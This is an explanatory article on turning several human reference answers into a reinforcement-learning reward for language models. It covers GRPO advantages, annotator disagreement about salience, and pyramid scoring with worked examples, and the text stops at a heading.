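# Building a reward signal from several human references that disagree about what matters

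## What is a reward signal, and why build one from several references?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring its attempts at a task. A scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward signal, and training adjusts the program to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers apply this method to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, after the models have learned to write fluent text by predicting the next word across a very large body of writing.

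For some tasks the reward is easy to compute. A maths problem has a known answer, and code either passes its tests or fails them. A request to summarize a news report or explain a diagnosis has no such check, because many different answers are acceptable. One remedy is to have a person write a good answer, called a reference, and score the model's answer by how close it comes to it. But if several people write references for the same request, they will include different things because they disagree about salience, which is how important a piece of content is for a given text, reader and purpose. Anyone combining their references into a single reward has to decide how to handle these disagreements.

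### How a reward changes a model

In a training step, the model writes several responses to the same prompt. The responses differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The scoring rule gives each response a number, and an algorithm then changes the model's internal settings to make higher-scoring responses more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable.

A widely used algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO drops that network and takes the average score of the group as the yardstick. Each response gets an "advantage":

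advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four responses score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.28, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first response more likely and the last less likely. Every word in a response gets the same advantage, so the model gets no direct information about which sentence was responsible for the score. That information emerges only over many prompts and samples (DeepSeek drew 64 responses per question). Two other terms in the algorithm limit how far one update can move the model and how far the model can drift from its earlier version.

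If all the responses in a group score the same, the formula makes every advantage zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the training signal fades. Content that earns nothing under the scoring rule therefore gets no encouragement, however useful a reader might find it. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, scores of 0.59, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.51 give exactly the same advantages as the scores above, although the gaps are ten times smaller. So when nothing else separates the responses, a scoring rule that slightly favors one kind of content pushes the model as hard as a rule that strongly favors it.

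GRPO spread quickly after DeepSeek used it to train its R1 model. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) thought R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's reinforcement learning on language models. GRPO is the most common choice in Shan and Shao's *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), used by eight of the 19 methods in the main comparison.

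### Where the number comes from

GRPO works with any scoring rule. For open-ended tasks, developers mostly take the number from one of three sources.

A **similarity reward** measures how much a response has in common with a reference. The measure can be crude. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU, a formula from machine translation that counts the short word sequences two texts share and penalizes texts that are too short. It trained a seven-billion-parameter model this way on a mix of human-written and machine-written references. The model's average score on four instruction-following tests rose from 34.3 to 44.6. Training the same model on a learned reward gave 45.9.

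**A weighted rubric.** A rubric is a list of criteria, each with a weight. A second language model, called the judge, checks a response against each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated seven to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question. In one version, they gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If a rubric has two essential criteria and one important one, a response that meets only the two essential criteria earns 2.0 out of 2.7, or 0.74.

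**A model fitted to pairwise preferences.** A pairwise preference is a person's statement that one of two responses is better. Developers fit a reward model to many such statements, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives each response a single score. No one has to write a reference or list criteria. Gunjal and colleagues object that such reward models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting. This concern has some basis. In a sample of 889 chatbot prompts, Chang and colleagues found that always picking the longer response matched people's choices 65.1% of the time.

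The source of the reward makes a large difference to the resulting model. *ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) trained the same small model on the same questions with four different rewards. The table shows the results on HealthBench, which tests medical conversations against criteria written by physicians, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about things like format and length, along with the average over seven benchmarks.

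| Source of the reward | HealthBench | IFEval | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model's overall impression | 44.43 | 34.20 | 49.53 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 45.97 | 45.66 | 51.79 |
| Similarity to one reference answer | 50.13 | 10.54 | 46.25 |
| A separate rubric for each question | 41.45 | 54.88 | 52.69 |

Similarity to a single reference gave the best medical answers of the four but the worst average. Li and colleagues suggest that good health answers tend to need specific content, which a strong reference already contains, while IFEval tests constraints that many different texts could meet. That seems plausible, but the experiment is only indirect evidence about what happens when people disagree over what to include, because a language model wrote the reference answers and the collapse concerns formatting and length more than content.

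Rubrics do not remove the dependence on references either. Gunjal and colleagues had language models derive rubric criteria from reference answers. On 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the trained model scored 35.9% with these rubrics and 32.0% with rubrics written without references. But criteria derived this way inherit whatever the reference's writer chose to include. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which deals with generating images of people wearing chosen clothes, describes this problem for tasks with many valid outputs. Criteria drawn from one reference are either too generic to be useful or so specific that equally valid alternatives lose marks.

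### Two good summaries and one reference

Summaries show the problem most plainly, because a short summary has to leave most things out. For *Examining the consensus between human summaries* (2003), van Halteren and Teufel collected 50 summaries, each roughly 100 words long, of a BBC report of about 600 words on the killing of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. They broke the summaries down into small facts and found 256 different ones, with between 32 and 55 in each summary. Only three facts appeared in all 50 summaries, and together they mean that Fortuyn was murdered.

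Suppose two writers each pick six facts from that report. Both say that Fortuyn was shot dead and that he was a politician. Anna's other four facts are about the crime: the attack happened outside a radio station, there were six shots, people chased the gunman, and the police arrested a man. Ben's other four are about the politics: Fortuyn campaigned on immigration, people expected him to do well in the election, he had received threats, and the government halted campaigning. Both summaries are correct, and a newspaper could print either one.

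Suppose Anna's summary is the only reference and the reward is coverage, the number of her facts that a response expresses. The model writes four responses. Two resemble Anna's summary and contain five of her six facts. The other two resemble Ben's and contain only the two facts that both writers chose. The rewards are 5, 5, 2 and 2, with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training pushes the model toward the crime and away from the politics. If Ben's summary had been the reference, and the responses resembling it had matched it equally well, the advantages would have the opposite signs. What the model learns about salience therefore depends on which of two competent writers happened to supply the reference.

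Much the same happens with real data. Van Halteren and Teufel used single summaries from their collection as the standard for ranking the rest. The rankings from two different standards had an average correlation of only 0.20, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical rankings). Correlations for individual pairs ranged from −0.51 to 0.85. Forty of the 50 writers were students working in a second language, which probably lowered the agreement somewhat. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007), in *The Pyramid Method*, found that the score of one fixed summary ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8 depending on whose summary served as the reference.

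Over a large training set with many writers, some of these accidents should cancel out. They cancel less if one person, or a few people with the same training and habits, wrote most of the references, because the same omissions then recur across prompts.

Collecting more references for each prompt can help slightly. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU agreed more often with people's choices between two responses as they added references. Agreement reached 74.2% with five references, compared with a little over 72% with a single reference from one of the best models they tried. However, language models wrote all the references in that test, and models may not differ from one another in the way that people do.

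### What several references leave undecided

With both Anna's and Ben's summaries as references, the reward no longer depends on which of them happened to get the job, but someone has to choose a rule for combining the two. One option is to average the coverage. Each of the four responses then scores 3.5, so all the advantages are zero and training doesn't push the model toward either the crime or the politics. Another is to score each response against the reference it matches best. All four responses then score 5, and the advantages are again zero.

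The two rules give different results when a third writer, Carla, picks the same facts as Anna. Under averaging, the responses about the crime now score 4 and those about the politics score 3. The standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as with Anna's summary alone. Ben's reference still counts in the average, but it doesn't change the direction or strength of the push. Under the best-match rule, all four responses still get 5, so training favors neither kind of summary. The example is simplified, since real responses mix the two kinds of content and differ in other ways too, but the choice between the rules still matters.

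The right rule depends on why the writers disagree. If Ben overlooked the arrest, his omission is an error, and the number of writers who include a fact is evidence of how much it matters. If all three writers would have accepted either selection and just ran out of space, a response should lose no reward for following Ben. If Ben was writing for readers who wanted to know what the killing meant for the election, his selection is a judgment about salience, and it isn't wrong just because Anna and Carla had other readers in mind. We cannot tell from the summaries alone which explanation is true.

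Existing scoring methods have a built-in way of handling disagreement among references, whether or not their users have thought about it. When BLEU has several references, it uses the highest count of each word sequence in any one of them, so a phrase that appears in one of five references can score as much as a phrase that appears in all five. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) proposed pyramid scoring, in which a fact counts for more when more references include it.

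It is useful to count how many references make a point because individual writers make mistakes and add things of their own, and a rule that gives full credit for anything in any reference will reward those too. Of the 256 facts that van Halteren and Teufel found, 87 were not in the BBC report. One of them, that the suspect was arrested on the scene, was false. Requiring several writers to agree would filter out many such mistakes and additions, but also any sound point that only one writer made.

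Building a reward from pairwise preferences still involves choosing how to weigh what different people want. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe that the usual method treats conflicting preferences as noisy readings of one shared truth. They argue that when people really do want different things, fitting a single reward to their choices also combines their preferences, like a voting rule, and settles trade-offs between them without showing how.

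Anyone who builds a reward from several people's work faces two questions. Does counting how many people agree exclude people like Ben, whose view of what matters is sound but uncommon? And would it be better to drop the references and ask people which of two responses they prefer?

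## How much do people disagree about what matters, and why?

People who pick out the important parts of a text agree only slightly more than chance, and the same person often chooses differently on another day. So when Ben's reference omits something that Anna's includes, he may have decided it didn't matter, or he may have left it out by accident and would have included it a week later.

### Choosing sentences and paragraphs

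The evidence goes back to early attempts to produce abstracts by computer. In *The formation of abstracts by the selection of sentences*, Rath, Resnick and Savage (1961) compared people with programs that chose sentences by looking for frequent words. The people differed much more in their choices than the programs, which differed very little, but less than if they had chosen at random. Six people each selected 20 sentences from each of ten Scientific American articles, and on average all six chose only 1.6 of the same sentences, or 8%, according to Passonneau and Nenkova (2003) in *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries*.

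That figure somewhat overstates the disagreement. One person out of six is enough to break unanimity, so if each person has a 65% chance of choosing a sentence, all six choose it only about 8% of the time. The figure also counts two people as disagreeing when they chose different sentences that made the same point.

When people repeated the task, they agreed with their own earlier choices only 55% of the time. Resnick (1961), in *Part II. The reliability of people in selecting sentences*, suggested that an article may have many equally representative sets of sentences. If so, people can differ from each other, or from their own earlier choices, without having made a mistake.

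To test summarizing methods for *Automatic Text Summarization by Paragraph Extraction* (1997), Mitra, Singhal and Buckley had two people mark the most important paragraphs in each of 50 encyclopedia articles. Each person had to choose a fifth of the article, or at least five paragraphs. Their selections overlapped by 46% on average. That was not far above the overlap of about 31% between one person's choices and a random extract that always included the introductory paragraph.

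Mitra and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the length limit. Readers first marked more paragraphs as important than the limit allowed, then had to drop some. These cuts were often close calls and somewhat arbitrary. Passonneau and Nenkova describe similar evidence from earlier work, in which the same people agreed well when they wrote very short summaries but less when they wrote longer ones. They could all find the main point, but they ranked the less important material differently. A set of references will therefore tend to contain a few points that nearly everyone includes and many more that each writer could easily have kept or dropped.

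### Models are more consistent than people

Language models differ from people in the same way that the word-counting programs did in 1961. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 13 models on four kinds of text. The researchers had each model summarize the same document in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, assuming that a model with less room drops the least important content first. They drew up 10 to 21 questions for each kind of text, such as what treatment a clinical trial tested, and measured how much of the answer to each question survived at each length. If a question could still be answered from a very short summary, they counted its answer as highly salient to the model.

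Eighteen experts separately rated the importance of the same questions on a scale from 1 to 5. How far two experts agreed depended heavily on the kind of text:

| Kind of text | Experts | Average correlation between two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcripts | 5 | 0.60 |
| Abstracts of clinical trials | 3 | 0.46 |
| Related-work sections of computational linguistics papers | 5 | 0.26 |
| Discussion sections of astrophysics papers | 5 | 0.16 |

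The likely reason is that physicians learn what a trial report should contain, whereas there is no settled convention for summarizing an astrophysics discussion.

The models were far more consistent. When a model repeated the task, its two sets of priorities had an average correlation of 0.98. But the correlation between the models' priorities and the experts' ratings averaged only 0.24, barely above the 0.22 of a baseline that filled its summaries at random. When the models rated the questions directly, their correlation with the experts was 0.32. The experts' correlation with one another averaged only 0.37 over the four kinds of text, which makes the models' low figures less damning. Still, the match between models and experts was also weak where the experts agreed fairly well. The experts rated general questions, and they might have made different choices if they had written summaries.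 The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may match people better.

The consistency is the more worrying result for anyone building a reward. Five references from language models could agree closely on what to include because the models share a set of priorities. A count of how many references include a point would then look like strong evidence of its importance, but it would be a poor guide to what five people would have chosen.

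### Physicians judging the same answer

Medicine is a useful test because the judges are experts and the stakes are high. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. For each judgment, a physician read a medical conversation and a model's response, then decided whether the response met one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 combinations of conversation, response and criterion.

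Borgohain and Mariathas coded these judgments as 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", then used a statistical model to divide the variance among its sources. Only 2.4% came from the physician, which means that few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Another 15.8% came from the criterion, since some criteria are harder to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case, or from how a particular physician reacted to it.

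That 81.8% overstates disagreement. The statistical model has no separate term for the response, so the figure also includes cases where both physicians agree that one response meets a criterion and another fails it. A rough calculation from the rate of disagreement suggests that these agreed differences make up a little over a quarter of the figure. The rest is still large, and Borgohain and Mariathas could explain little of it. The criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed. No two medical specialties differed reliably. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. A model that tried to predict disagreement from features such as response length did only slightly better than guessing.

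Missing information did affect disagreement. For some prompts, other physicians had already agreed on what kind of uncertainty was present, if any, and the table compares cases by that classification. The odds ratio is the odds of disagreement divided by the odds in cases with no uncertainty, so 1 means no difference.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Share with disagreement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
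| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Missing context in the prompt divided physicians more than unsettled medical questions did. If the prompt leaves out the patient's age or medication, each physician has to make an assumption, and the assumptions will differ. When the medical question itself is unsettled, perhaps physicians can still agree that a good response should admit the uncertainty, though the estimate for medical ambiguity is compatible with a modest effect in either direction (its 95% interval runs from 0.82 to 1.25). The result suggests that clearer prompts would remove some disagreement, but probably not most of it, since the type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variance. Nobody added the missing context to see whether disagreement fell.

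The study has two important limits. In 94.1% of the cases there were exactly two graders, so nearly every disagreement is a tie, with no way to identify a minority view. Also, no physician judged the same case twice, so some of the disagreement could reflect the kind of inconsistency within one person's judgments that Rath and colleagues found in 1961. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a breast biopsy study in which pathologists who re-examined slides of a borderline condition gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

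The physicians were also applying criteria that someone else had chosen. Two people can agree that an answer should explain when to seek emergency care and still disagree about whether one vague sentence is enough. People who write references also have to decide what belongs in the answer, which leaves more room for disagreement. The 22.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much their references would differ.

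### Five reasons why a point is missing

Suppose a patient asks, "Can I take ibuprofen for my back pain?" and two doctors each write a reference answer. One warns that ibuprofen can harm people with kidney disease, and the other doesn't mention kidneys. The difference has at least five possible explanations.

In a case of **carelessness**, the second doctor meant to include the warning but forgot, and would add it at once on seeing the first answer. Fatigue, distraction or a misread instruction could have caused the omission, so we can't infer anything from it about how important the warning is.

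**Lack of space.** The doctor had only 60 words and used them on the dose and the risk of stomach bleeding. With 100 words, the doctor would have included the kidney warning. The omission shows that the doctor ranked the warning below those two points, but not whether it belongs in a longer answer. Lists of causes of disagreement in labelling tasks, such as those that *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) reviews, include ambiguous texts, personal opinions and changes in a person's state of mind. Lack of space doesn't obviously fit in these lists, since a person who picks a label doesn't run out of room.

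**Writers know different things.** The second doctor may have left out the kidney risk because they don't know about it, or because they have seen blood tests showing that the patient's kidneys are healthy. The omission is a reason to trust the reference less in the first case and more in the second. Writers also differ in what they expect readers to know. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, two of the five astrophysicists gave a study's broader context the lowest possible rating, partly because they thought experts would fill it in themselves. Another astrophysicist gave it 4 out of 5.

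**People can disagree because they read the request differently.** The first doctor took the patient to be asking whether ibuprofen is safe, and the second whether it works for back pain. Both readings are reasonable. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which sorted by hand the reasons people prefer different chatbot responses, found that disagreement often arises when a request is underspecified and each response answers a different valid interpretation of it. Missing context seems to have affected the HealthBench physicians in the same way. The two doctors' references answer different questions, so a combined count would mix them up.

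**Different values.** Both doctors know about the risk and read the question the same way. The first thinks patients should hear about any serious danger, while the second thinks a long list of unlikely harms frightens people away from useful treatment. They might still disagree even with more time, space or information. *Diverging Preferences* found similar splits over how much detail a response should give and whether a model should refuse a request for safety reasons, though some of the differences over detail are probably just taste.

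These causes can work together. For example, a word limit forces the second doctor to drop something, and the doctor chooses what to drop based on their values. The five explanations still call for different responses, but the reference alone doesn't show which ones apply, because its text would be the same under all of them.

### Leaving a point out is not objecting to it

Suppose five doctors answer the question and only one warns about kidneys. The other four might all be happy to see the warning in someone else's answer, or they might all want to remove it because they think it does more harm than good. They disagree with the doctor who included it only in the second case, but a count of references gives the warning one vote out of five in both. The count also doesn't measure how important the warning is to that doctor, who may have added it as an afterthought or may consider it the one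 thing the patient has to know.

An omission can therefore mean that the writer objects to a point, thinks it optional, or never thought of it. To find out which, someone has to ask the writers a further question. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried this kind of follow-up on a different task, in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label. They later judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, made sense, giving 7,732 judgments on 1,933 explanations.

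Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed these data in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* and estimate that a judge typically had about a 90% chance of accepting an explanation. That figure includes judges' ratings of their own explanations and of many others that supported a label they had also chosen, so it doesn't show how often people accept a choice that differs from theirs. But the procedure can measure that, and it would carry over to references. After the doctors have written their answers, someone would pool all the points and ask each doctor whether each point is essential, acceptable or better left out.

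### Is disagreement information or error?

For decades, researchers who collected human labels to train models mostly treated disagreement as noise. They asked several people, took the majority answer and discarded the rest. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argued that this practice wrongly assumes a single correct answer, because people may have different perspectives and a question may have several plausible answers.

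Taking the majority label can discard reasonable judgments as well as possible mistakes. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, describe an item in which 100 people read that technological advances generally come in waves and judged whether it follows that advances in electronics come in waves. Eighty-two said it does, 17 said it neither follows nor is contradicted, and one saw a contradiction. The 17 have a point, because something can be true of technology in general and false of electronics. The single vote for a contradiction is harder to defend and may have been a slip.

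Xu and colleagues make an empirical claim and a claim about values. The empirical claim is that people often have reasons for disagreeing. They report that people disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two datasets of preferences between chatbot responses, and that pure error explains fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. The claim about values is that developers should preserve disagreement as an expression of human diversity, whether or not doing so makes a model more accurate. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, for example because they want a model to give one clear answer wherever it can.

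Chew and colleagues add some support for the empirical claim. They measured error in two ways, by whether a label differed from the consensus and by whether the person who gave it later rejected it. On ambiguous items, the odds that a label differed from the consensus were about nine times as high as on other items, but the odds that people later rejected their own label were about a third lower. So people tended to stand by many of the choices that a consensus standard counts as mistakes. The first result is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues used the pattern of labels to identify ambiguous items. The data also come from only four people doing one task.

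Everyone in this debate accepts that some disagreement is plain error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) attributes part of it to inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes, and recommends fixing those. It reserves "signal" for disagreement that arises when a task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience. But the same task can produce both kinds. Of the two doctors who answered the same patient, one left out the kidney warning because he forgot it, and the other because he thinks such warnings do harm.

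One way to separate the two is to look for patterns. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) is a statistical model that uses information about people's backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping disagreements between groups. On synthetic data with known right answers, it recovered those answers better than traditional methods of combining labels. But a method that looks for group patterns will have trouble with someone who disagrees for a good reason that nobody else in their group shares, because from the labels alone that person may look much like someone who wasn't paying attention.

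Error can also be mistaken for reasonable disagreement. Chew and colleagues warn that a stable pattern of disagreement doesn't prove that each side has a valid view. Two people may agree consistently because they use the same bad shortcut, or one group may know less than the other. Asking for explanations helps, but Xu and colleagues concede that it doesn't fully solve the problem. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested automatic methods for telling error from reasonable variation in 2024, GPT-4 did best but still did worse than people. Current models may well do better.

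### What makes a minority judgment legitimate

A minority judgment is a view about what matters that fewer than half of the people consulted hold. Under a workable definition, such a judgment is legitimate, regardless of how many people agree, if the person who made it still stands by it on later review and can give a factually correct reason for it that serves the request. The definition covers judgments about what to leave out as well as what to include.

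The later review is meant to catch slips. It will also catch some of the close calls people make when they run out of space, since someone with no settled preference may well choose differently the second time. Standing by a choice isn't enough, though, because people also stand by mistakes. The false claim of an arrest at the scene, from van Halteren and Teufel's collection, would fail however firmly its writer defended it. The last condition excludes reasons unrelated to the reader's needs, such as a doctor's wish to promote a particular drug.

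Ben's choice to write about the election would pass if he confirmed it later and explained that his readers wanted to know what the killing meant for Dutch politics. Of the 100 people who judged the sentence about electronics, the 17 would probably pass. The one who saw a contradiction would need to explain why, and might have a reason nobody had thought of.

The hardest part of the test to apply is judging whether a reason serves the request. If the other writers decide this and accept only reasons that would have changed their own answers, the test turns back into a majority vote. It works better to ask them whether a competent person trying to help this reader could have made the choice. People can often say yes even when they wouldn't make that choice themselves. When the disagreement is about values, they may say no, and then whoever builds the reward has to decide which values it should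 allow.

The procedure also takes a lot of human time. Van Halteren and Teufel's collection has 256 facts and 50 writers, so asking every writer about every fact would take 12,800 judgments for one news report. Four or five references would require far fewer, but a training set may contain thousands of prompts, and each would need its own round of questions.

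## How does pyramid scoring turn several references into one number?

Pyramid scoring uses only the references people have already written. It measures a point's importance by how many writers included it, so a new text scores well if it expresses points that many of them chose.

### Why one reference was not enough

Passonneau and Nenkova devised the method in 2003 because they were dissatisfied with the scoring at the Document Understanding Conference, where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested summarization programs every year. A judge compared each summary with a single human summary. Software cut the human summary into clauses, and the judge estimated, in steps of 20%, how much of each clause's meaning the new summary expressed. The score was the average over all the clauses, so a clause that any competent writer would have included counted no more than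 one that only the human summary's writer would have chosen.

By this measure, people summarized poorly and inconsistently. Ninety human summaries from the 2003 conference averaged 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, ranging from 0.10 to 0.82, and the same writer could do well on one set of articles and badly on the next. Passonneau and Nenkova attributed this more to the measure than to the writers. They accepted that no single best summary exists and took this, as Nenkova and Passonneau put it a year later, as "a foundation rather than an obstacle".

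### Finding and weighting the content units

An annotator starts by reading all the references side by side, looking for sentences with similar content. Nenkova and colleagues give an example from six summaries of articles about industrial espionage in the car industry. All six have a sentence about Jose Ignacio Lopez, a manager who moved from General Motors to Volkswagen. One writer wrote "He left GM for VW in March 1993", while another mentioned only the alleged recruitment of GM's procurement chief. The annotator then looks in such sentences for smaller pieces of meaning that the summaries share. Each piece is a content unit, formally a Summary Content Unit, and can be as short as one word but no longer than a clause.

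The weight of a unit is the number of references that express it. All six writers report that Lopez left GM for VW, so that unit has a weight of 6. Three of them date the move to March 1993, so the date has a weight of 3. The references don't have to use the same wording. One summary's sentence about the recruitment never mentions Volkswagen, but the rest of the summary makes clear who the recruiter was, so the annotator counts it.

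The annotator also writes a plain-language label for each unit, such as "Lopez left GM for VW". To write it, the annotator has to decide exactly what meaning the passages share. The label is also a useful reminder later, since the words "in March 1993" mean little on their own.

Annotators can revise units as they work. In four summaries about a crisis at Philippine Airlines, every writer mentioned a debt of about $2 billion, which at first looked like a single unit. But only three added that the airline couldn't repay it. Passonneau and Nenkova therefore split the unit in two, giving the debt a weight of 4 and the inability to repay it a weight of 3.

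A unit that appears in only one reference has a weight of 1. The annotator then arranges the units in tiers by weight. The Philippine Airlines pyramid had two units with weight 4, six with weight 3, 12 with weight 2 and 15 with weight 1. The method takes its name from this shape, with a few facts that everyone mentions at the top and many that only one person mentions at the bottom.

Annotators have some freedom to decide where one unit ends and another begins. Passonneau and Nenkova analyzed the Philippine Airlines summaries separately and found 33 and 37 units, before agreeing on 35. The choice of units changed the scores of three of the four summaries by 0.03 at most. The fourth scored 0.82 with one set of units and 0.74 with the other.

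The way annotators divide content also tends to favor points that many writers share. When several people make the same point, the differences between their versions show where to split it, as with the airline's debt. A point that only one person makes has no other versions to compare, so it is more likely to stay whole. Nenkova and colleagues observe that high-weight units are usually smaller than low-weight ones. Passonneau, McKeown and colleagues, in *Applying the Pyramid Method in the 2006 Document Understanding Conference*, report that they encouraged annotators to split shared units in some cases and to merge units of weight 1 with others where possible. They did this to make matching easier, but it probably also means that a sentence on a popular topic can contain more units, and heavier ones, than an equally long sentence on something only one writer mentioned.

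### Scoring a new text

To score a new text, an annotator goes through the pyramid and marks every unit that the text expresses. A point that the text repeats counts only once, and a point that isn't in the pyramid has a weight of zero. The total weight is

D = (1 × D₁) + (2 × D₂) + … + (n × Dₙ)

where n is the number of references and Dᵢ is the number of units of weight i that the text expresses.

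A long text can collect a high total just by including a lot. The method therefore divides D by Max, the highest total possible for a text with a given number of units, X. An ideal text takes its units from the top of the pyramid and moves down a tier only after using everything in the tier above. If |Tᵢ| is the number of units in tier i, and j is the lowest tier that the ideal text has to draw on, then

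Max = Σ (i × |Tᵢ|) + j × (X − Σ |Tᵢ|)

with both sums running from i = j + 1 to n. For example, an ideal text with 15 units about Philippine Airlines would include both units of weight 4, all six of weight 3 and any seven of the 12 with weight 2. Max is then 8 + 18 + 14 = 40. The pyramid score is

P = D / Max

The score has two versions, which differ only in the value of X. In the original pyramid score, X is the number of units in the text itself, including any that aren't in the pyramid. This version rewards good selection of content, and a text scores 1 if no other selection of the same size would have had a higher total. In the modified score, X is the average number of units in the references, so a text is rewarded for conveying as much important content as an ideal text of typical length.

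### A worked example

Suppose five people read a report on a hospital that is closing a ward, and each lists the five facts that a good answer should contain. All five include the closure. Three fill their other four places with facts about the budget, and two with the effects on patients.

| Unit | Fact | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| a | The hospital is closing the ward | 5 |
| p | The hospital overspent last year | 3 |
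| q | The closure will save £2 million a year | 3 |
| r | The ward's staff costs had risen sharply | 3 |
| s | The hospital plans to sell the building | 3 |
| t | The nearest similar ward is 40 km away | 2 |
| u | Waiting times will get longer | 2 |
| v | Current patients have to move by March | 2 |
| w | Some treatments will no longer be available locally | 2 |

The best possible total for five facts is 5 + (4 × 3) = 17. The average reference also has five facts, so the two versions of the score are the same for any text with five facts and differ for texts with more or fewer.

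| Facts in the text | Total weight | Original score | Modified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, p, q, r, s (budget only) | 17 | 17/17 = 1.00 | 17/17 = 1.00 |
| a, p, q, r, t | 16 | 16/17 = 0.94 | 16/17 = 0.94 |
| a, p, q, t, u | 15 | 15/17 = 0.88 | 15/17 = 0.88 |
| a, t, u, v, w (patients only) | 13 | 13/17 = 0.76 | 13/17 = 0.76 |
| a | 5 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/17 = 0.29 |
| a, p, q, r, s and a fact nobody listed | 17 | 17/19 = 0.89 | 17/17 = 1.00 |
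| All nine facts | 25 | 25/25 = 1.00 | 25/17 = 1.47 |

Each time a patient fact replaces a budget fact, the score falls by 1/17, or about 0.06. The text with only patient facts matches what two of the five people wrote, but it scores only 0.76 against the pyramid they helped build. Real references can also score this low. The four summaries about Philippine Airlines scored 0.95, 0.89, 0.85 and 0.76 against the pyramid built from them.

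A pyramid allows more than one ideal text. Nenkova and Passonneau show a pyramid with two units in the top tier and four in the next, where six different selections of four units get a perfect score. In the ward example, a text with four facts scores 1 if it has the closure and any three of the budget facts. But only facts in the same tier are interchangeable. Swapping a budget fact for a patient fact lowers the text's score, even if the two kinds of answer are equally good for different readers.

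The last three rows of the table show how the two versions differ. A one-sentence answer that reports only the closure gets a perfect original score, because no answer of the same size could do better, but its modified score is only 0.29. A text that adds an irrelevant or false claim to the five best facts loses about a tenth of its original score and none of its modified score. Passonneau and Nenkova mention that incorrect information could be given negative weights, but they didn't use them. The modified score can also exceed 1, as it does for the text with all nine facts. Nenkova and colleagues note that this never happened in practice, even with human-written summaries.

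The conference used both versions in 2005 and only the modified one in 2006, partly because the original score requires a count of everything in the text, and annotators were unsure how to divide up content that wasn't in the pyramid. In 2005 the modified score was also less sensitive to annotators' mistakes and separated systems more clearly. The two versions correlated closely (0.96 across 25 systems), but every system had the same 250-word limit, so extreme cases like those in the table were unlikely. A developer who used either score as a reward would need some other way to control length.

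### What the weights assume

Using a count as a weight depends on the assumption, stated by Nenkova and colleagues, that "the summary writers are equally capable, and good at the summarization task". If one of the five people in the ward example were a nurse who knew that waiting times would be the most serious consequence, the nurse's choice would still add only 1 to that fact's weight.

Even with equally capable writers, Passonneau and Nenkova regard frequency as only an indirect sign of importance. They tested this informally by asking people to read four existing summaries of each of two sets of news articles, in some cases along with the articles themselves, and then write new 100-word summaries. Occasionally, a fact from only one original summary appeared in all the new ones. They concluded that its original weight had been low by accident. They don't report how often this happened,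 and seeing a fact in someone else's summary may make people more inclined to use it. But the result suggests that some writers who leave a point out would include it if they saw it.

The other assumption is that a fact's importance is proportional to the number of writers who include it, so a fact from four writers is worth twice as much as a fact from two. Nenkova and colleagues defend this only briefly, calling it "simply the most natural and intuitive" choice and noting that the method works with other weights.

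The choice of weights matters a good deal for texts with an uncommon selection of facts. In the ward example, squaring the weights would make them 25, 9 and 4, and the text with only patient facts would drop from 0.76 to 41/61, or 0.67. If every unit in the pyramid had the same weight, the text would score 1, as would any other text made up of five facts from the pyramid. Nenkova and colleagues consider scoring without weights, using the pyramid only as a pool of acceptable content, but object that this discards the information about importance that comes from having several references. That is true, though some of the differences in the counts may only reflect which readers the writers had in mind.

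### Factoids

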